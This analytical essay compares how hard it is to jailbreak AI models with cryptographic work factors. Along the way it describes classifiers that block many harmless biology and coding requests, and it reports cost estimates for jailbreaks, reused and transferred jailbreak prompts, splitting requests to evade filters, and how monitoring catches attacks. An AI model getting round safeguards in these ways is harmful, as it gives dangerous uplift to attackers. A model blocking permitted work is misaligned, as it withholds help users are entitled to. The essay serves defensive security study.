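The averages for Grok and Gemini count minor variations on one idea as separate jailbreaks. A second estimate discounts these variations and includes the cost of confirming that an attack is reliable. Depending on the area, it ranges from $102 to $206 for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini. Both ranges exclude biology, where no random combination was universal against any of the four models. This fits the UK institute's finding that developers defend biology best.

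The $14,200 figure is a different kind of estimate, because nobody found a jailbreak at that price. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in every thousand do. An attacker choosing at random from the same pool would then need more than 300 tries on average, and the cost of those tries is the lower bound. The real cost could be much higher, and if no combination works, the attacker would fail regardless of how much they spent.

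The bound also depends on how long FAR.AI searched. Ten times as many failed attempts on the same models would have raised it roughly tenfold. The bound applies only to this kind of search. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because they were too expensive to run at this scale. A better method might find a jailbreak for less than $14,200, so FAR.AI wrote in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the result is "not a certificate of safety".

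A work factor in cryptography is easier to interpret. It measures the effort a known attack takes, so the easiest possible attack takes that much or less. FAR.AI's prices for Grok and Gemini are also upper bounds, since the team found jailbreaks at those prices.

Timm and colleagues also tested some earlier models, which gives a limited view of change over time. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks either. The expert-chosen attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but in every other area Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3.

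FAR.AI attributes the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. These defences seem to have impressed Gleave, who has studied attacks on AI systems for a decade. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the interviewer said he had been "fairly bearish" about such defences until recently.

Both models that resisted attack now have successors. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported in September that two outside organizations and Gray Swan had tested the new model's cybersecurity safeguards, and that the company had no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. "Critical" is the top level of Anthropic's severity scale, so this does not rule out less serious ones.

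### The cost in false positives

All of FAR.AI's requests were harmful, so its ranking does not reflect how often a model refuses harmless ones. A safeguard that blocked every request would have scored perfectly. Fable 5 was blocking nearly every biology request when FAR.AI tested it in July.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model in June with almost all biology queries blocked. When a classifier detects a restricted request, a less capable model answers instead. Harmful and useful requests can be hard to tell apart. Making a live vaccine, for example, involves growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic therefore added a safety margin, blocking many requests that were very probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It judged that the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

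Anthropic estimated at launch that the safeguards, across all subjects, triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, far more than the 0.05% of traffic that Cunningham and colleagues reported for their classifiers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of sessions and the second a share of queries, and Fable 5's safeguards covered many more subjects. But the lower rate doesn't hold for a more capable model with broader restrictions.

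In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Users now get Fable's own answers to more questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, which rules Fable out for professional biology research.

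Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research requests. But FAR.AI's July result applies to the stricter version, so it can't show how well the August version resists jailbreaks.

The cybersecurity changes came with Fable 5.1 in September. Anthropic expected about 60% fewer interruptions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. That change reduces the number of blocked requests even if the classifier is no more accurate.

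But more capable models also need stronger safeguards. Anthropic explains in Fable 5.1's safety documentation that it kept a wider safety margin for the model because it was better at cyberattacks. Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more often than those of Opus 5, a less capable model. To keep the risk constant as its models improve, a developer must therefore make its classifiers more accurate or block more harmless requests.

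Blocking harmless requests can drive customers away. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). The article gives no measure of lost business.

### Computing power for attack and defence

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) found that extra computing power helps attackers more than defenders. The experiments used two families of open-weight models, ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an email was spam, because success is easier to measure in classification than in open-ended conversation.

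The defence was adversarial training, in which the researchers attacked a model, added the attacked examples to its training data, retrained it and repeated the cycle. They measured the attack success rate as the share of previously correct answers that an attack turned into errors. On several tasks, five rounds cut that rate from above 90% to below 20%.

They then asked how much computing power an attacker would need to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender used more for training. At every model size they studied, when the defender's computing power doubled, the attacker needed more, but less than twice as much. If both sides doubled their computing power, attacks would succeed more often. In encryption, by contrast, lengthening the key adds far more work for the attacker than for the defender.

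The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more computing power than defending it. This prediction extrapolates from models much smaller than today's leading ones and assumes that the defender has trained against the right attack. When the researchers moved the attacking text from the end of a message to the beginning, no model reliably stayed resistant.

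The comparison also concerns rates of growth, which can make the attacker's position look better than it is. A defender has to train the model only once, while the attackers in this study had to run a new search for every example. An attacker with a universal jailbreak could reuse it and avoid much of that work.

Howe and colleagues measured this balance only for adversarial training, not for the separate classifiers that developers now put around their models. Those classifiers have improved in a way that a study of computing power would not capture. Anthropic's final system in 2026 held up at least as well under red-teaming as the one it replaced, while using 3.5% of the computing power.

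## Where a language model differs from a cipher

The history of SHA-1 is a guide to AI safeguards only if language models resemble ciphers and hash functions in the ways that shaped it. The argument from one to the other relies on three premises:

- The target stays fixed. Nobody could patch SHA-1, only replace it, so the collision attack published in 2005 still works on it.
- The defender can buy a large margin of safety. A longer key or fingerprint costs little to use and multiplies the attacker's work.
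- The attacker works unseen. Leurent and Peyrin ran their SHA-1 attack for two months on rented graphics cards, and no defender was in a position to notice or stop them.

A fixed target and secrecy help the attacker, while a security margin that is easy to add helps the defender. So even if none of the three premises held for AI models, that alone wouldn't make models easier or harder to protect than ciphers.

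### Fable 5 and the fixed target

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with strong safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. A small group of partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government learned of their report. On 12 June it imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

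Anthropic objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a narrow technique that had turned up a few minor software flaws, all already known. Anthropic argued that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that recalling models over a finding like this would stop nearly all new releases.

At the end of June, Anthropic added that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model the company tried could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. On the severity scale Anthropic later drafted, a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools rates 0.

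Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and said she was not being paid for it. She told The Atlantic that the testers had asked Fable for help finding and patching bugs, which she saw as just "the model working as intended" for defence (reposted in Willison, 2026).

Anthropic had given its cybersecurity classifiers a wide safety margin, so that a minor jailbreak would unblock only requests that were probably harmless. By the company's rules, Amazon's researchers did get past a safeguard, but they obtained routine defensive work. Cryptographers, by contrast, rarely need to argue about whether an attack succeeded, because anyone can compute the fingerprints of two files and see whether they match.

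Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. By comparison, ten years after the first attack on SHA-1, the web industry was still debating whether to allow new SHA-1 certificates.

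A hosted model is therefore not a fixed target. But the 99% figure applies to one technique, and blocking one technique may leave similar ones open. When researchers first automated the search for jailbreaks, Schneier (2023) wrote in *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* that OpenAI could patch the published example, but that there were "infinitely more where that came from" and nobody knew how to fix them in general.

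Filters let a company respond quickly because it doesn't have to retrain the model, but they have a similar weakness. Quanta Magazine reported in December 2025 that cryptographers had shown that a filter around a powerful model always leaves gaps an attacker can exploit.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Open-weight models are much closer to SHA-1. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine reported in *Security Stress Test* that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, refused every harmful request they made directly. But a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on every request, whether about weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes, succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability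 in biology, chemistry and coding.

The researchers used DeepSeek's own hosted service, where the company could have added a filter. The old jailbreak worked because DeepSeek had not fixed the weakness, not because the weights were public. But because the weights are public, DeepSeek can protect only its own service. It can't change the copies people have downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on those copies will keep working.

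The pattern recurred in November. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), found that the model gave harmful help for 0.3% of direct requests. Using the same short piece of text every time raised that figure to as much as 99.4%.

A downloaded model is in some ways harder to defend than SHA-1. The person who downloads it can retrain it to remove the refusals altogether. A forger gains nothing by altering SHA-1 on their own computer, because the victim's software still computes the original function.

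Once people stop accepting SHA-1 signatures, attackers can't use a SHA-1 collision against them. Releasing a safer model doesn't protect people in the same way, because the attacker chooses which model to use. Someone who can't jailbreak Fable 5 can use a weaker model instead. FAR.AI broke two models for under $300 each, as it reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

An attack on a fixed algorithm keeps working after it is discovered, so as knowledge of attacks accumulates, so do working attacks. Attackers of a hosted model also build on earlier work, as the agents in *Claudini* did with more than 30 existing methods, but a particular jailbreak can stop working as soon as the developer changes a classifier.

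Defenders accumulate knowledge too. OpenAI re-tested its GPT-6 Astra model against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. Such checks are necessary because an old attack could work again on a new model or with a looser classifier.

Outsiders often can't see these changes. Rando, Zhang and colleagues complain in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that developers patch closed models without announcing it. A researcher who finds that last month's jailbreak now fails may not know whether the developer fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked that example. SHA-1, by contrast, hasn't changed, so anyone can still check a 2005 result against the same function.

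### No equivalent of a longer key

Longer encryption keys require so little extra computation that designers can choose a very large security margin. Even substantially better attacks then leave the cipher safe in practice, as happened with AES-256.

Nobody knows of a setting that makes a language model harder to attack by a calculable amount. Developers can add classifiers or train the model on more attacks, and both help, but they can't calculate how much extra work this creates for an attacker. Rando and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the lack of a precisely defined problem, since "harmful" has no formal definition and an attacker may enter any text. They see little hope of quantifying a defence's security under these conditions.

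Even testing a defence is difficult. In a talk called *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, who worked on the paper with Rando, said he could find out in two days whether a new defence for an image classifier worked. He didn't think anyone in the world knew how to do that for a language model. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI asked whether text might be easier to defend, since there are far fewer possible inputs than with images. Carlini agreed that it might, but worried that nobody would be able to tell whether a defence had succeeded.

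Unlike lengthening a cipher's key, widening Anthropic's "safety margin" doesn't multiply the attacker's work by a known factor, and users lose more legitimate answers each time it is widened.

Figures from Gray Swan give a sense of how far today's safeguards are from a cryptographic margin. At the 1.4% chance per attempt that its tracker gives for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons, and if every attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

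1 − (1 − 0.014)^*n*

For 50 attempts this is 1 − 0.986^50, or about 51%. For 100 attempts it is about 76%.

If OpenAI halved the rate to 0.7%, an attacker would need about 100 attempts for an even chance of success. Halving the rate doubles the attempts needed, as adding one bit to a key does, but it may take the developer months of work. The developer would have to halve the rate about 74 times before an even chance required 2^80 attempts, the work factor of a brute-force collision in SHA-1.

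The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and real attackers could do much better or much worse than it predicts. If 1.4% of jailbreak techniques always work on a model and the rest never do, someone who tries 50 techniques chosen at random has about an even chance of finding one that works. Picking one technique at random and repeating it 50 times gives a 1.4% chance, the same as a single attempt. An attacker who learns from each failure may succeed sooner than the formula predicts, and one who has found a working technique can reuse it.

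Results from Gray Swan's public competitions suggest that success is unevenly spread among participants. In one set of results, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke the models' safeguards 157,308 times, or 2.8% of the time. Only 1,179 of them succeeded, averaging 133 breaks each. Skill probably explains part of this, but persistence may too, since many of the others may have sent only a few messages.

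### Attempts that a company can see

No attacker could send a company 2^80 messages, and far fewer might attract its attention. Codebreaking can be more passive, as Schneier described in his 2020 essay *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*. An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic and decrypt it on their own computers at their own pace, without the senders noticing anything unusual. Someone attacking a machine-learning system through its normal interface has to send it inputs, so the attack is less passive. Schneier still thought it much safer for the attacker than hacking into the computer that runs the system, since the attacker is using the system as intended.

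The owner of a hosted model can use those inputs to defend it. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, a policy it says has real drawbacks with customers. It aims to make universal jailbreaks expensive to develop, and to detect and shut down any that succeed. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Failed jailbreak attempts can therefore make later ones harder, unlike failed guesses at an encryption key, which have no effect on the key.

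*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by the AI governance research organization GovAI, classes monitoring and access control as "deployment-level" safeguards and training as a "model-level" one. Only the effects of training remain when someone downloads a copy of the model's weights. An attacker can then try as many inputs as they like on their own computer, without a developer logging those inputs or banning their account.

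That privacy can also help them attack hosted models. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) covered jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and then got to work on leading systems. An attacker who can do this needs to send the company only the finished jailbreak, so monitoring may catch its use but not the search that produced it. Monitoring therefore gives more protection when jailbreaks rarely transfer between models, or when the attacker has to adapt them to the target's own classifiers.

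### Whether the field will mature

Schneier's 2020 essay compared machine-learning security with cryptography in the 1990s. Attacks were easy to find, and researchers often broke a new defence soon after its publication. Cryptography settled down as people understood attack and defence better, and he expected machine learning to do the same, though only after years of work. After that, he thought, the weakest point would be the ordinary software around the model, as it is with encryption.

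In 2026 he wrote more about what is still missing. In January, Schneier and Raghavan argued in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) that resisting such attacks "requires fundamental advances in AI science". A week after the Fable 5 suspension, Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) that there is "no foolproof way" to stop people from using AI models for harmful tasks. He expected other leading models to be at most a few months behind Fable, and open models less than a year behind, so a ban could only delay the problem briefly.

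Four days later, Schneier (2026) posted *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, a two-sentence note saying that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". Commenters connected this with the pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator, not with Amazon's report. One doubted that it meant much, since Pliny seemed to have needed a collection of tricks and experience that almost nobody else has.

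None of this contradicts the 2020 forecast, which set no date and depended on scientific progress. Schneier doesn't use his saying about attacks in the 2020 essay or in either June post about Fable. Applying it to jailbreaks extends what he wrote about ciphers, and that extension shouldn't be attributed to him.

Rando and colleagues are more pessimistic than Schneier was in 2020. They argue that stopping an attacker from fooling an image classifier with tiny changes to each pixel should have been far easier than stopping jailbreaks. Researchers had a precise limit on the changes, a clear test of success and efficient ways to search for attacks, yet they had not solved the problem after a decade. In his talk, Carlini described a defence from a leading security conference. When he changed one character in the code used to test it, the classifier's accuracy under attack fell to about 5%. Jailbreaks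 have no agreed limit or test of success, so Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress.

Rando and colleagues consider whether preventing jailbreaks might be simpler in one respect than classifying images, because some answers are harmful in any context, while an image classifier has to label every picture correctly. They respond that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. Others argue that newer models are already harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but they see barely any improvement against the strongest ones, and it takes only one rare success to cause serious harm.

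Their paper dates from February 2025, and later results partly support and partly weaken its argument. The best-defended models have become much harder to jailbreak, which matters even if no model is secure against every attack. The paper also argued that people were better than automated searches at finding the strongest attacks. That was no longer reliably true by early 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack got past classifiers that had withstood nearly all human red-teaming. But the same result supports the paper's main concern, because the human tests had given little warning that the attack would succeed.
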